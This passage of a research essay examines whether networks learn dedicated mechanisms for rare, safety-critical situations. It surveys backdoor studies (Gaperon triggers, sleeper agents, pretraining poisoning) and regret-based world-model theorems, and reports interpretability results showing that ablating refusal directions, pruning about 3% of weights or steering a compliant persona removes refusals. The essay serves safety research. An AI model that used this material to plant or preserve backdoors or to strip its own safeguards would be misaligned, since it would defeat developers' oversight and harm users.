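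Gradient descent can learn a rare class slowly even when the class is distinct from all the others. Kunstner and colleagues prove this for a case in which all the examples in a class are identical and different classes are orthogonal. Under gradient descent, the loss on a class falls in proportion to 1/(*πt*), where *π* is the class's frequency and *t* is training time, so a class that is ten times rarer takes ten times as long to reach the same loss. Under sign descent, which uses only the sign of each gradient component, the loss falls exponentially at a rate that doesn't depend on frequency.

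A trigger phrase that appears nowhere else in the data comes close to this ideal case, and networks trained with Adam should be able to learn it quickly. However, many of these experiments used the whole dataset for each update, so every update included the rare classes. When a language model is trained, a one-in-ten-million example is absent from nearly every batch, which limits how much any optimizer can help.

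Safety-critical situations are often much less distinctive. A question about a toxic chemical may come from a student or a poisoner. A command to delete a folder looks the same whether or not a backup exists, and a message from someone in crisis may just sound tired.

A network learns a rare case more slowly when it resembles common cases that need a different answer. For example, a linear model might be trained with squared error on two inputs that need different answers, one common and one rare. The inputs are vectors of length 1 with a dot product of 0.95. Training on the common input quickly undoes any change that the rare input makes in the direction they share. Only the part of the rare input at right angles to the common one can make a lasting difference, and progress is proportional to the square of that part's length, which is 1 − 0.95², or about 0.1. The model therefore needs roughly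 ten times as many updates from the rare example as it would if the two inputs were orthogonal. A deep network can learn features that separate the inputs better, but it also needs examples to learn those features.

Openly harmful requests are easy for developers to write in large numbers and contain obvious signs of harm, unlike disguised requests and many emergencies.

### What a planted trigger looks like inside

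A backdoor is useful for studying rare behaviors because researchers know exactly what triggers it. A group at Inria, a French research institute, studied Gaperon, a family of English and French language models whose developers planted harmless triggers during pretraining. A three-word Latin phrase makes the models switch from English to French, and another makes them switch to German.

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, looked for the parts of the models responsible for the switch. They compared real triggers with fake Latin phrases of the same length, copying activations from one run into the other to find which parts carried the difference. They concentrated on attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. Of the ten heads most important for a trigger, between three and six were also among the ten most important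 for the output language in ordinary text, depending on the model and language. Chance would produce almost no overlap, so the switch relies partly on heads that the models also use for ordinary text.

Recognizing the trigger takes more specialized computation. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun et al., 2026) traces the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model. Attention heads in the early layers combine the pieces of the phrase, and no single head contributes more than about 3% of the total effect. The resulting signal passes through the middle layers in a form that probes for French mostly miss, but disrupting it there stops the switch to French. The last layer turns the signal into French words and accounts for about 63% of the effect.

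The model had also learned a trigger slightly broader than the exact phrase. It worked at least 96% of the time in five of the six possible word orders, and about 70% of the time with the words fully reversed. Shuffling the pieces within and between the words eliminated the signal.

Antoun and colleagues then broke the models' activations into individual features. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but ablating them rarely prevented the switch in language. Other features, in the main stream of activations that passes from layer to layer, did control the switch. In the best run, ablating a selected set of these reduced the share of triggered prompts that switched to French by 79 percentage points. The German trigger was easier to detect than to imitate by activating features directly, which the researchers attribute to German making up less than 1% of the training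 data.

In these models, a rare behavior consists of a fairly specific recognizer connected to general machinery for producing a language. The borrowing view describes refusal similarly, but with a recognizer that responds to harm instead of a fixed phrase. The comparison is limited because triggered examples made up roughly 0.02% of the Gaperon training mixture, about a hundred times the share that was enough to backdoor Souly and colleagues' largest model. Lasnier and colleagues also leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing parts in the same way.

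### Whether trained-in behaviors last

Later training may not remove a rare behavior that a network has learned. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., January 2024) reported that backdoors could survive standard safety training, including fine-tuning on good responses, reinforcement learning and training against examples that brought out the bad behavior. Backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving the training process. Training against examples that brought out the behavior sometimes taught a model to recognize its trigger more precisely, which hid the behavior without removing it.

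*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* complicates earlier findings with a replication that tested five versions of a backdoor in Llama models with 8 billion or 70 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one version and failed on the other four. Fine-tuning on pirate-style answers stopped the behavior in three versions and mostly stopped it in a fourth, even though the training data never included the trigger. But the backdoor returned when the researchers trained a model to talk normally again, so the pirate training had probably only suppressed it.

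The outcome also depended on the optimizer, the model and how the researchers created the backdoor. Training on data derived from written reasoning made the backdoors less durable, the opposite of the 2024 result. The smaller model's backdoors were no easier to remove. With so few versions, it's hard to say which of these factors matters in general.

Backdoors from pretraining may behave differently, since much more training follows. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean text, their language-switching backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the backdoor examples. They didn't test whether backdoors survive realistic safety training. Hu, Hu and colleagues later found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) that behavior planted in pretraining can survive clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and that it persists more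 as models grow from 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters.

De la Fuente and Conmy found that good behavior can be fragile too. They studied a model that developers had trained to behave well in simulated high-stakes situations, such as those where an agent might cause someone's death to serve its own ends. Further fine-tuning on harmless data could erase the good behavior while leaving the model's general abilities intact. The behavior lasted better if the model had first trained on documents explaining the principles behind it, or if the researchers had mixed ordinary examples written by the model itself into the safety training from the start. It weakened if they added those examples only after the safety training.

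The difference may depend on how much each behavior overlaps with ordinary training. Ordinary data seldom activates the recognizer for a unique phrase, so later updates may leave it mostly unchanged. Judging what to do in a dangerous situation probably uses many of the same features as everyday conduct, and later training changes those features constantly. The pirate experiment suggests that even a distinctive trigger offers only partial protection, because later training can still change the responses it triggers. This explanation is a guess, since nobody has yet compared the two kinds of behavior in the same model with equal numbers of examples.

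## What the good regulator and related theorems require in rare situations

The argument's third premise is that no theorem implies that a network must have internal structure for situations its tests hardly cover. Several well-known results seem to contradict this, since they conclude that any sufficiently capable agent must contain a model of its surroundings. Whether they apply to rare situations depends on how each one defines "capable" and "contain a model".

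### The good regulator theorem

The oldest of these results comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) considered a regulator that responds to a system it doesn't control, as a thermostat responds to the weather. The system's state, *S*, and the regulator's response, *R*, together determine an outcome, *Z*, such as the indoor temperature. They counted regulation as successful when it minimizes the outcome's entropy, a measure of variation that is zero if the outcome is always the same and rises as the probabilities spread over more outcomes.

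*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) gives a careful modern version of the theorem. It assumes that the regulator sees the exact system state *S*, and that *S* and the regulator's response *R* together determine the outcome. Under these assumptions, if a regulator achieves the lowest possible outcome entropy and adds no unnecessary randomness, then *R* is a deterministic function of *S*, meaning the regulator always responds to the same state in the same way.

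To prove this, suppose that in the same weather the thermostat sometimes brings the room to 20 degrees and sometimes to 25. One of those temperatures is at least as common as the other overall. If the thermostat always produced that one in that weather, the outcomes would be more concentrated and the entropy lower, so it can't have been optimal. An optimal thermostat could still alternate randomly between two responses that both lead to 20 degrees, but Conant and Ashby exclude that as unnecessary complexity.

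The good regulator theorem proves less than its paper's title suggests. A constant function is also deterministic, and *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* points out that in some setups a "good" regulator gives the same response whatever the system does. It would be odd to call such a regulator a model. "Good" also means only that the outcome has low entropy, so a thermostat that reliably heats the room to 350 degrees Fahrenheit counts as good.

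The theorem also describes a regulator only by the probability of each response in each state, so two devices that respond identically count as the same regulator even if they work differently inside. As John Wentworth notes in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), the proof shows that a good regulator is equivalent to one that first works out the state of the system and then responds to it. It doesn't show that any particular regulator works this way.

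The original theorem's proof applies to every state with a probability above zero, however rare, because any error would make a regulator less than optimal. The result may not hold for rare states if we accept regulators that are even slightly worse than optimal. Suppose a regulator always produces the same outcome except in one state, which occurs once in ten million times and which it always gets wrong. The entropy of its outcomes is about 0.0000025 bits, compared with one bit for a coin flip. This regulator would easily pass if we accepted any within a thousandth of a bit of the best.

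### When the model has to be inside

Wentworth repairs the theorem by assuming that the regulator has some internal structure. The regulator receives information in two parts and must choose what to store from the first before it sees the second, which determines the decision it faces. Suppose it always decides optimally, stores as little as possible, and can face a varied enough set of decisions. Then what it stores is equivalent to the probability distribution over the system's states given the first part. The set of decisions is varied enough if, whenever two such distributions differ, at least one decision has a different best answer under each.

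Suppose, for example, that a night nurse must leave the shortest note that still lets the morning staff treat every patient perfectly. The nurse must mention an allergy to any drug the staff might give and leave out an allergy to a drug the hospital never uses. Perfect care requires mentioning an allergy even to a drug the hospital gives once in ten years. If near-perfect care is enough and each added word counts against the note, the nurse can leave that allergy out.

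This version of the theorem does constrain the regulator's internal structure, but it assumes exact optimality, which trained networks never reach. It also favors small memories, which counts against storing anything that rarely matters.

In *Selection Theorems* (2021), Wentworth uses that name for results about which kinds of agent a process such as evolution or training will favor in a broad class of environments. The best-known examples, the coherence theorems, show that any strategy not dominated by another is equivalent to maximizing expected utility, which is again a claim about behavior. Wentworth separately asks whether agent-like behavior implies an agent-like internal architecture.

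### Reading a model out of an agent's choices

More recent theorems use regret, which measures how far an agent falls short of the best achievable performance, instead of assuming perfection. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that can take on many different goals in one environment. The environment has a finite number of states, and taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′ with some fixed probability *P*. The paper defines a world model as a set of estimates of all these probabilities.

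A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth *n* is the number of subgoals in the longest one. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to depth *n*,

agent's chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance of success

If δ is 0.1, the agent must do at least 90% as well as the best possible agent on every single goal. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can observe such an agent's choices can work out estimates *P̂* of the environment's probabilities, with errors no larger than

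|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof estimates a probability from the agent's choices between bets. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a gate 30% of the time. The agent's first move commits it to one of two bets on the next 50 pulls, either that the gate will open at most *k* times or that it will open more than *k* times. As *k* increases, the better bet changes from "more than *k*" to "at most *k*". The best possible agent switches at *k* = 15, and 15 divided by 50 gives the probability, 0.3. An agent with some regret may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less exact, but using more pulls makes it more exact again.

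Each pull adds two subgoals, so 50 pulls correspond to a depth of 101. The proof requires the agent to be competent only at bets like these, and it holds for any architecture and training method.

### An event that happens once in 10,000 tries

Now suppose that the gate opens with a probability of only 0.0001. With *n* = 101 and δ = 0.1, the bound is

√( 2 × 0.0001 × 0.9999 / (100 × 0.9) ) ≈ 0.0015

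The bound permits an error fifteen times the probability. For it to guarantee an estimate within 10% of the true value, the agent would have to be competent at goals about 2.2 million subgoals deep. That is about 1.1 million pulls of the lever, during which the gate would open about 111 times. The required depth grows in proportion to 1/*P*, so an event with a probability of one in ten million would need about 2.2 billion subgoals. Richens and colleagues likewise conclude from their formula that for any agent with some regret or a limited horizon, there can be low-probability transitions it doesn't have to learn.

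The bound is loose here because the bets don't test the agent's knowledge, rather than because the proof is wasteful. The chance that the gate opens at all in 50 pulls is about 0.5%, so "at most *k*" is the right bet for every *k*, including zero. An agent that was certain the gate could never open would make the same choices as one that knew the exact probability. Its bets would stay optimal up to 6,931 pulls, after which the gate is more likely than not to open at least once.

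But the competence condition covers every goal, and some other goals depend on rare events. Suppose that one action has a one-in-10,000 chance of starting a fire and another has none. If the goal is to avoid a fire on the next step, the risky action succeeds 99.99% of the time, well within the 10% margin, so the agent needn't know the difference. If the goal is to start a fire, only the risky action can work. An agent that chose the other action would have no chance of success, while the best agent would have a small one, so it would violate the condition. A margin too loose to require the agent to know how to avoid a rare disaster can therefore still require it to know how to cause one.

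Knowledge of how to avoid the fire becomes necessary only over many steps. If the goal is to get through a series of steps without a fire, an agent that always takes the risky action stays within the margin as long as the series has no more than 1,053 steps.

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal at every goal that ends with its next step, even if we can't infer any bounds on the transition probabilities from its choices. The agent only needs to know which action is most likely to achieve the goal. An assistant deciding whether to answer one message is closer to this case than to an agent carrying out a hundred-stage plan.

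Actual agents are unlikely to meet the condition on every goal. Richens and colleagues trained agents on varying amounts of experience in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. At every depth they tested, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. The researchers still recovered a world model with a low average error, which fell with depth at the rate the theorem would have predicted. This result is encouraging for recovering world models in general, but much less so for rare situations. The environment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, so the largest possible error in one of them adds only 0.0005 to the average.

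### Regret on average

Requiring an agent to do well on every goal is also far from how developers train and test networks. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces this requirement with a limit on average regret over a specified distribution of tests, which are again bets on what will happen after certain actions.

The main tool is a lemma about a single bet with two sides, one of which must win. Let *m* be the margin, meaning how far the probability of the event is from one half, and let *w* be the probability that the agent picks the worse side. Then

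regret = *w* × 4*m* / (1 + 2*m*)

If an event is 90% likely, the margin is 0.4 and the fraction is about 0.89. An agent whose regret on this bet is 0.01 can therefore pick the wrong side at most about 1.1% of the time. If the event is close to a coin flip, the margin is close to zero and the agent can pick either side with little regret. An agent with low regret must therefore distinguish situations that call for opposite bets, as long as the bets have clear answers and come up often enough in the tests.

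Nayebi uses this to prove several results, including a version of the theorem by Richens and colleagues in which low average regret guarantees a low average error in the recovered world model. The average error gives equal weight to every combination of state, action and next state, so rare combinations count as much as common ones. But an environment with 1,000 states and ten actions has ten million combinations, so each has little effect on the average, and the theorem guarantees nothing about any particular one.

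Another result covers agents that can't see the full state of their environment and have to rely on memory. If two histories end in the same observation but call for opposite, confident bets, an agent that remembers them identically must get at least one of them wrong. Low regret therefore limits how often an agent can confuse such histories in memory.

Two-sided bets are a crude way to measure rare events, because betting against an event is right whether its probability is one in a hundred or one in ten million. An agent can therefore bet perfectly without distinguishing the two. Nayebi gets around this by letting the agent choose between the event and lotteries with different known chances of winning. But with 100 evenly spaced lotteries, the lowest chance of winning is 0.5%, and the agent can still treat any rarer event as impossible. Lowering that chance to 0.01% would take 5,000 lotteries.

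### Dividing by the share of the tests

The consequence of averaging takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose that a situation makes up a share *p* of the tests, and that the agent's regret is *r* in that situation and *q* on average everywhere else. Its average regret *d* is then

*d* = *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *q*

Regret is never negative, so *p* × *r* can't be larger than *d*, and therefore

*r* ≤ *d* / *p*

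Since regret can't exceed 1, this limit restricts the agent only if *p* is larger than *d*. Otherwise, the agent can fail every time in the situation and still meet it.

If an agent has an average regret of 0.01 and a situation makes up 0.001 of the tests, the formula limits the agent's regret in that situation to 10. This is no limit, because regret can't exceed 1. Failing there every time would add only 0.001 to the average, so the agent could still have an average regret of 0.009 on everything else. To guarantee a regret of at most 0.1 in the situation, the average would have to be 0.0001 or lower. For a one-in-ten-million situation, it would have to be 0.00000001 or lower.

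Nayebi's theorems also divide by *p*. One of them sorts the tests into blocks and, within each block, limits how often the agent's memory can confuse histories that call for opposite bets. The limit is 2*d* divided by *p* and by a number that depends on the margin. With the figures above and a margin of 0.4, the limit is about 22, which rules nothing out because this frequency can't exceed 1. Nayebi states that the tests have to put real weight on informative cases, and that no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent draws distinctions its goals never test.

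Developers can raise this share on purpose, as they do in safety fine-tuning. If dangerous requests made up half of an evaluation, an average regret of 0.01 would limit average regret on those requests to 0.02, but only for the kinds of dangerous request the evaluation included.

### How stakes enter

In the formula so far, all failures count equally. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves a result in which some failures can count more than others. The result concerns an agent placed in one of several environments without being told which. If two environments require different actions in a state that looks the same in both, a good enough agent must remember something that distinguishes the two environments.

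For example, an agent might clean up servers for two clients, only one of whom keeps backups. Both servers eventually show the same prompt, which offers to delete a folder. The agent should accept for one client and decline for the other, and it can know which client it is working for only from what it saw earlier. According to the theorem, its memory must differ between the two cases if, for every goal and every client, it falls short of the best possible score by less than

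½ × chance of reaching the prompt × discount for delay × cost of the wrong choice

Suppose the agent reaches the prompt in one job out of a thousand, the wrong choice loses 10 points, and delay doesn't matter. The threshold is then 0.005 points, so the theorem wouldn't apply to an agent that could be as much as 0.01 points short of the best score. If the wrong choice lost 1,000 points, the threshold would be 0.5 points and the same agent would have to remember.

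High stakes can therefore make up for rarity, but only if the score reflects them. If the score measures how much disk space the agent frees, deleting the only copy of a client's records doesn't lower the score, and the theorem doesn't require the agent to remember whose records they are. The expected loss described in the first section has the same gap, since it has no term for harm.

Yamin and colleagues also require the agent to be nearly optimal for every goal in every environment. A rare client therefore counts as much as a regular one, and the requirement weakens only when the agent is unlikely to reach the prompt during a job. This is a much stronger assumption than low regret averaged over jobs as they naturally occur.

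### Long tasks and compact models

One good argument that capable agents must handle rare situations well is that such situations become likely over a long enough task. If a situation has a one-in-a-thousand chance of arising at each step, an agent will meet it in about 63% of 1,000-step tasks. If a single mistake there ruins the task, then *p* is effectively 0.63, and an average regret of 0.01 limits regret on the affected tasks to about 0.016. The requirement becomes stricter as agents take on longer tasks.

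This reply works for many practical hazards, such as a server that occasionally drops its connection. It is less convincing for a one-in-ten-million situation, which would arise in only one in 10,000 such tasks. It also holds only if mishandling the situation makes the agent fail its task. An agent that deletes the wrong backups may still finish its task, and one that helps with a dangerous request has done what the user asked.

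A better reply is that an agent doesn't learn each fact about the world separately. Someone who knows that a die is fair and that its rolls are independent can work out that the chance of five sixes in a row is one in 7,776, without ever having seen it happen. The theorems treat each transition probability as a separate unknown, but real environments have regularities, and a compact model that captures them will cover many rare cases without having to learn each one. Richens and colleagues similarly argue that learning a set of simple tasks could, in principle, give an agent enough knowledge to generalize to tasks it never trained on.

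This is the borrowing view again, and it may well be how large networks handle most rare situations. But it is a claim about what training tends to produce, not about what a theorem requires. An agent with a compact model gets almost the same score as one with the same model plus one disastrous exception, so a limit on average regret with any realistic margin cannot rule out the second agent. To expect the first instead, we need a reason to think that training favors simple solutions. The experiments by Huang and colleagues in an earlier section give mixed support for this, since some of their models memorized examples of a rare task instead of finding its rule.

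Compact models also work best when the rare case follows the same rule as common ones, as five sixes in a row does. They help less with safety-critical cases that resemble ordinary ones but need a different answer.

### Information is not a mechanism

Even where the theorems apply, they don't establish that an agent has a dedicated mechanism. Richens and colleagues claim only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. An observer recovers the model by offering the agent many different bets and combining its answers. A table that listed the right move for every goal would pass the same test, because it would contain all the same information, but no part of it would represent a probability.

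The result that Nayebi calls "informational modularity" establishes that an agent's memory must preserve the relevant distinctions within each block of tests. Despite the name, it does not prove that agents develop separate modules for separate kinds of task, because one shared memory can preserve the distinctions for all the blocks. The result is therefore compatible with general structure, a dedicated mechanism, or any mixture of the two.

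Wentworth's version of the theorem comes closest to a claim about internal parts, because it assumes an agent with a memory between two stages and proves what that memory must contain. But it does not specify how the memory encodes its contents. To find out whether a network has separate parts for refusal, researchers have to look inside it with tools such as ablation.

### What a theorem about safety would have to assume

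A theorem of this kind would apply to safety-critical behavior only if its measure of performance gave dangerous situations enough weight. The theorem could assume a limit on regret in every such situation, or use an average in which their share is well above the permitted regret. Training methods that target worst-case performance try to make an assumption like this true.

A theorem about refusal would also need a measure that counts declining a harmful goal as success, and someone would have to specify which goals are harmful. In the theorem by Richens and colleagues, an agent that refuses a goal has no chance of achieving it, so its regret on that goal is 1. A model that declined to help make a weapon would fail their test of competence, and an ideally competent agent in their sense would pursue every achievable goal it received. The knowledge that their theorem guarantees would be as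 useful for causing harm as for preventing it.

The environments would have to change as well. In their results on fully observable environments, Richens and colleagues and Nayebi assume that an agent can get from any state to any other. This assumption suits their proofs, which require the agent to try the same action repeatedly. But it excludes irreversible events, such as a death or permanent data loss, where a single failure matters most.

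Finally, a theorem about mechanisms would need assumptions about the network's internal structure, such as Wentworth's limit on memory. Each of these additions seems possible, and Yamin and colleagues already include a penalty for the wrong choice.

The third premise therefore holds for these theorems, at least where an agent's performance is an average with a realistic margin for error. A stronger theorem would assume that the agent acts well in dangerous situations, including ones its developers never thought to test. But whether networks do so is the question at issue, so such a theorem could only establish what else would have to be true of them if they did.

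## Whether refusal has a dedicated mechanism

No theorem establishes what a network must contain for dangerous situations, so researchers have to examine real networks. Refusal is a convenient place to start because they can produce it on demand and recognize it easily. They have found internal directions and weights that control refusal in many models. How much we can learn about safety from these findings depends on what we want from a mechanism.

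### Four tests of a mechanism

A mechanism is separable if removing it harms one behavior and little else. "Dedicated" has meant "separable" so far, and researchers test for separability with ablation.

A mechanism is broad if it works across the forms a situation can take, including wordings, languages and formats absent from training. It is connected if the model acts whenever it detects the situation. Researchers can check this by comparing what a probe finds in the activations with what the model does. A mechanism is persistent if it survives later training on other things.

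A mechanism can pass the first test, separability, without being broad, connected or persistent. For example, three assistants might each use a single internal part to refuse plainly worded harmful requests. In the first assistant, the part isn't broad, because it responds only to ten phrases that were common in the fine-tuning data. In the second, it isn't connected, because it recognizes harm in any language but triggers a refusal only in English. In the third, it works everywhere but isn't persistent, because fine-tuning the assistant on cooking recipes erases it. Ablating the part would end these refusals in all three assistants and leave their arithmetic intact, so all three would get the same perfect score for separability.

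A behavior can also fail the first test and pass the others, as a model's command of grammar probably does.

Breadth and connection are easy to confuse because a failure of either one lowers the refusal rate. For harmful requests in a particular form,

refusal rate = *d* × *c* + (1 − *d*) × *u*

where *d* is the share of requests that the model detects as harmful, *c* is the share of those that it refuses, and *u* is the share of undetected ones that it refuses anyway. Suppose *u* is zero and a model refuses 27% of harmful requests in an unfamiliar format. It may detect 90% of them and refuse only 30% of those, or it may detect 27% and refuse them all. The first model has a poor connection and the second has poor detection, but their responses alone look the same.

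### One direction, then several

Most of this research starts from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), in which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 openly available chat models from five families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they compared the average activations on harmful and harmless requests and selected a single direction along which the two averages differed.

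The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests. Ablating the direction made them refuse far fewer and give unsafe answers. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests. When asked about the health benefits of yoga, one model replied that it couldn't provide such information because yoga could be dangerous. Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction was necessary and sufficient for refusal.

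Refusal therefore does well on the separability test. Ablating the direction had little effect on most other abilities, though it lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Some of that damage seems to come from an imprecise choice of direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) used gradient descent to search for directions that control refusal with fewer side effects. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating a direction found by the original method lowered the TruthfulQA score from 55.8 to 47.8, while ablating one found by gradient descent lowered it only to 51.4. Across seven models, the drop was about 40% smaller on average with the new directions.

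With the same search, Wollschläger and colleagues found that many directions control refusal and that these directions form cones. A cone is the set of all directions you can make by adding together a few basic ones in any positive amounts. Every model they tested had cones of up to five dimensions, and larger models in the Qwen 2.5 family seemed to support more dimensions than smaller ones.

Several refusal directions could still belong to one mechanism. Ablating one direction can change how strongly another appears in later layers, even when the two are at right angles. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore counted two directions as independent only if ablating either one left the strength of the other unchanged in every layer they examined. They found several directions that came close to this standard and still affected refusal, though each new one had a weaker effect than the last. In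 Gemma 2 2B, the effects of ablating several of them added up, which suggests that refusal has more than one mechanism. But they optimized every direction toward the same target responses, which may have limited how different the mechanisms they found could be.

In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) later studied which parts of a network produce the refusal direction. Each layer of a transformer has a block of attention heads and an MLP block, which processes each position in the text separately. They intervened on these blocks one by one in four models. Between 28% and 48% of the blocks leading up to the direction were enough to reproduce 88% to 101% of the effect of ablating it. They call this sparse, although it is a large share of the blocks for a single behavior. They looked for a sufficient set of blocks, which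 may not be the smallest one.

Intervening on all the other blocks instead had almost no effect in two models, with success rates of 1.6% and 3.3%. The rates were higher in Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3 4B, at 17.8% and 34.6%. In those two models, blocks outside the main set apparently also carry information relevant to refusal. This redundancy is good for robustness, but it is unclear whether it comes from the models' architecture, training or size.

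### Different reasons to refuse

A chat model also declines requests that are incomplete, beyond its abilities, or based on the assumption that it is human. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a separate direction for each of eleven categories of refusal and compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The similarity was 0.92 between the directions for hate speech and help with crimes, but only 0.13 between those for general safety refusals and incomplete requests.

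Despite these differences, pushing the activations along any of the directions had much the same effect. The models refused more often, on both harmless and harmful requests. The style of the refusals varied most. Some directions produced moral objections, while others produced a terse expression of confusion or a reminder that the model isn't human.

Joad and colleagues then broke the activations of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B into individual features. They found a small core of features that many kinds of refusal share and a long tail of features specific to a topic or style. Ablating the safety direction worked poorly in Llama, which they take as a sign of redundant paths.

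Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) compared seven categories of harmful request in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. They found a similar core of features that were important for refusal in every category, seven in Gemma 2 2B and ten in Llama 3.1 8B. Changing these shared features affected refusal more than changing the features specific to a category, even for requests in that category. This suggests that refusing requests about quite different harms relies on the same few features. It doesn't establish that the same is true for unfamiliar wordings or languages.

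So a network doesn't seem to build a separate mechanism for each kind of dangerous request. This matters for the argument from rarity because a kind of request with few training examples can use a mechanism learned mainly from other kinds.

### Recognizing harm is not the same as refusing

Arditi and colleagues found their direction by comparing harmful requests, which models usually refuse, with harmless ones, which they usually answer. That comparison can't distinguish a representation of harm from one of refusal. To separate them, researchers need harmful requests that the model answers or harmless ones that it refuses.

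Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used such cases and found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. At the end of the user's request, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful. At the end of the whole prompt, just before the response, they clustered by whether the model was about to refuse. The harmfulness direction varied somewhat with the type of harm, while the refusal direction was more consistent.

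To test whether the harmfulness and refusal directions do different things, Zhao and colleagues asked models whether a request could cause harm and had them reply either "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, the models usually answered "No". Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No".

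The second result is weaker than it looks, because "No" is also a typical way to begin a refusal. The refusal direction might make that word more likely regardless of how the model assesses the request. A reader raised a similar concern under the researchers' summary post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*. The researchers replied that they had designed the task so that the two directions would lead to opposite answers, and that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by directly eliciting refusal words. The experiment establishes that the directions have different effects, but it is less clear that the model's assessment of harm stays the same when its refusal changes.

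Other evidence supports the same conclusion, however. Zhao and colleagues found that some adversarial prompts weakened the refusal signal while leaving the harmfulness signal largely intact. They also built a detector from the model's own harmfulness representation. On persuasively phrased harmful requests, the detector was right 75% of the time in the model Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to spot unsafe content. In the formula above, *d* was fairly high for these requests, so when the model answered one, a low *c* was the more likely cause.

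*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) reports that harmfulness and the decision to refuse largely share a direction in five models, with cosine similarities of 0.69 to 0.86. The similarity depends heavily on where and how researchers measure it. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) reports values from 0.16 to 0.98 for a single model, GPT-OSS. The highest value comes from a position where the examples used to define the two directions overlap so much that he calls the result close to tautological. Harmfulness and refusal therefore seem to be distinct but correlated, and to become harder to tell apart near the point of decision.

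If the two directions are distinct, developers can try to strengthen the link between them. *HARC* (2026) introduces a fine-tuning method that couples them, and reports that it makes models safer without reducing their general abilities. Training can therefore target this link directly instead of relying on more examples to strengthen it.

### Refusal depends on the model's persona

Even a strong refusal signal may not lead to a refusal. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) shifted the activations of two models toward a compliant persona (a persona is the character a model adopts in its replies) and gave them 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, and Qwen2.5 7B's from 69.0% to 31.9%.

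The persona direction's cosine similarity with the refusal direction was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, so it wasn't just the refusal direction reversed, which would give −1. With the intervention, Llama complied with 42% of the requests, but 56% of its responses were incoherent or otherwise broken, so the intervention also did some general damage.

To test whether the persona was responsible, Zhong and Li removed the persona direction again. Removing it in the layer where they had added it brought Llama's refusal rate back to 96.8%, but this only undid the original change. Removing it two layers later restored the rate to 85.9%, while removing a random direction there left the rate at 1.6%. Strengthening the refusal direction helped only in late layers. Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes a refusal signal, but the persona prevents it from affecting the response.

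This is a failure of connection, and it involves parts of the network that aren't specific to harm. An ablation study with the usual helpful persona would miss it. Both models are fairly small, though, and artificial changes to activations may be larger than any that occur in a normal conversation.

### Where refusal sits in the weights

A network's weights are more direct evidence than its activations of how much of the network is used by safety training.

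In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for safety-critical weights in two Llama 2 chat models. They scored every weight by its importance for refusing harmful requests. Removing the top-scoring weights from the smaller model eliminated its refusals, but it also reduced average accuracy on six ordinary tasks from 58% to about 35%. The model evidently uses many of these weights for understanding and writing text in general, not only for refusal.

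The researchers then excluded weights that were also important for ordinary tasks, which left less than 3% of all weights. Removing these made the model answer most harmful requests, while its average accuracy stayed above 50%. A second method, which divides each weight matrix into simpler components, isolated about 2.5% of those components.

The 3% is best understood as the size of the part that refusal doesn't share with other abilities, because the method discards everything shared. People often cite it as the size of the whole safety mechanism, but the first result shows that the shared part matters too. Refusal in these models looks like general structure with a small dedicated addition.

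Wei and colleagues also trained a probe on each attention head. The probes on more than half of the heads distinguished harmful from harmless requests with over 95% accuracy, but removing the heads with the most accurate probes isolated refusal less effectively than removing the 3%. Information about harm is therefore widespread in the network, while the parts specific to refusal are concentrated, as one would expect if a small link connects that information to a response.

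Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, measured how much refusal they could transfer by copying selected weights from a safety-trained model into one without safety training. They did this for two pairs of models, with the same architecture within each pair. For one pair, they tested the modified model on 100 harmful requests that the safety-trained model had refused and the other had answered. Copying all the MLP weights produced 61 refusals, and copying all the attention weights produced 8.

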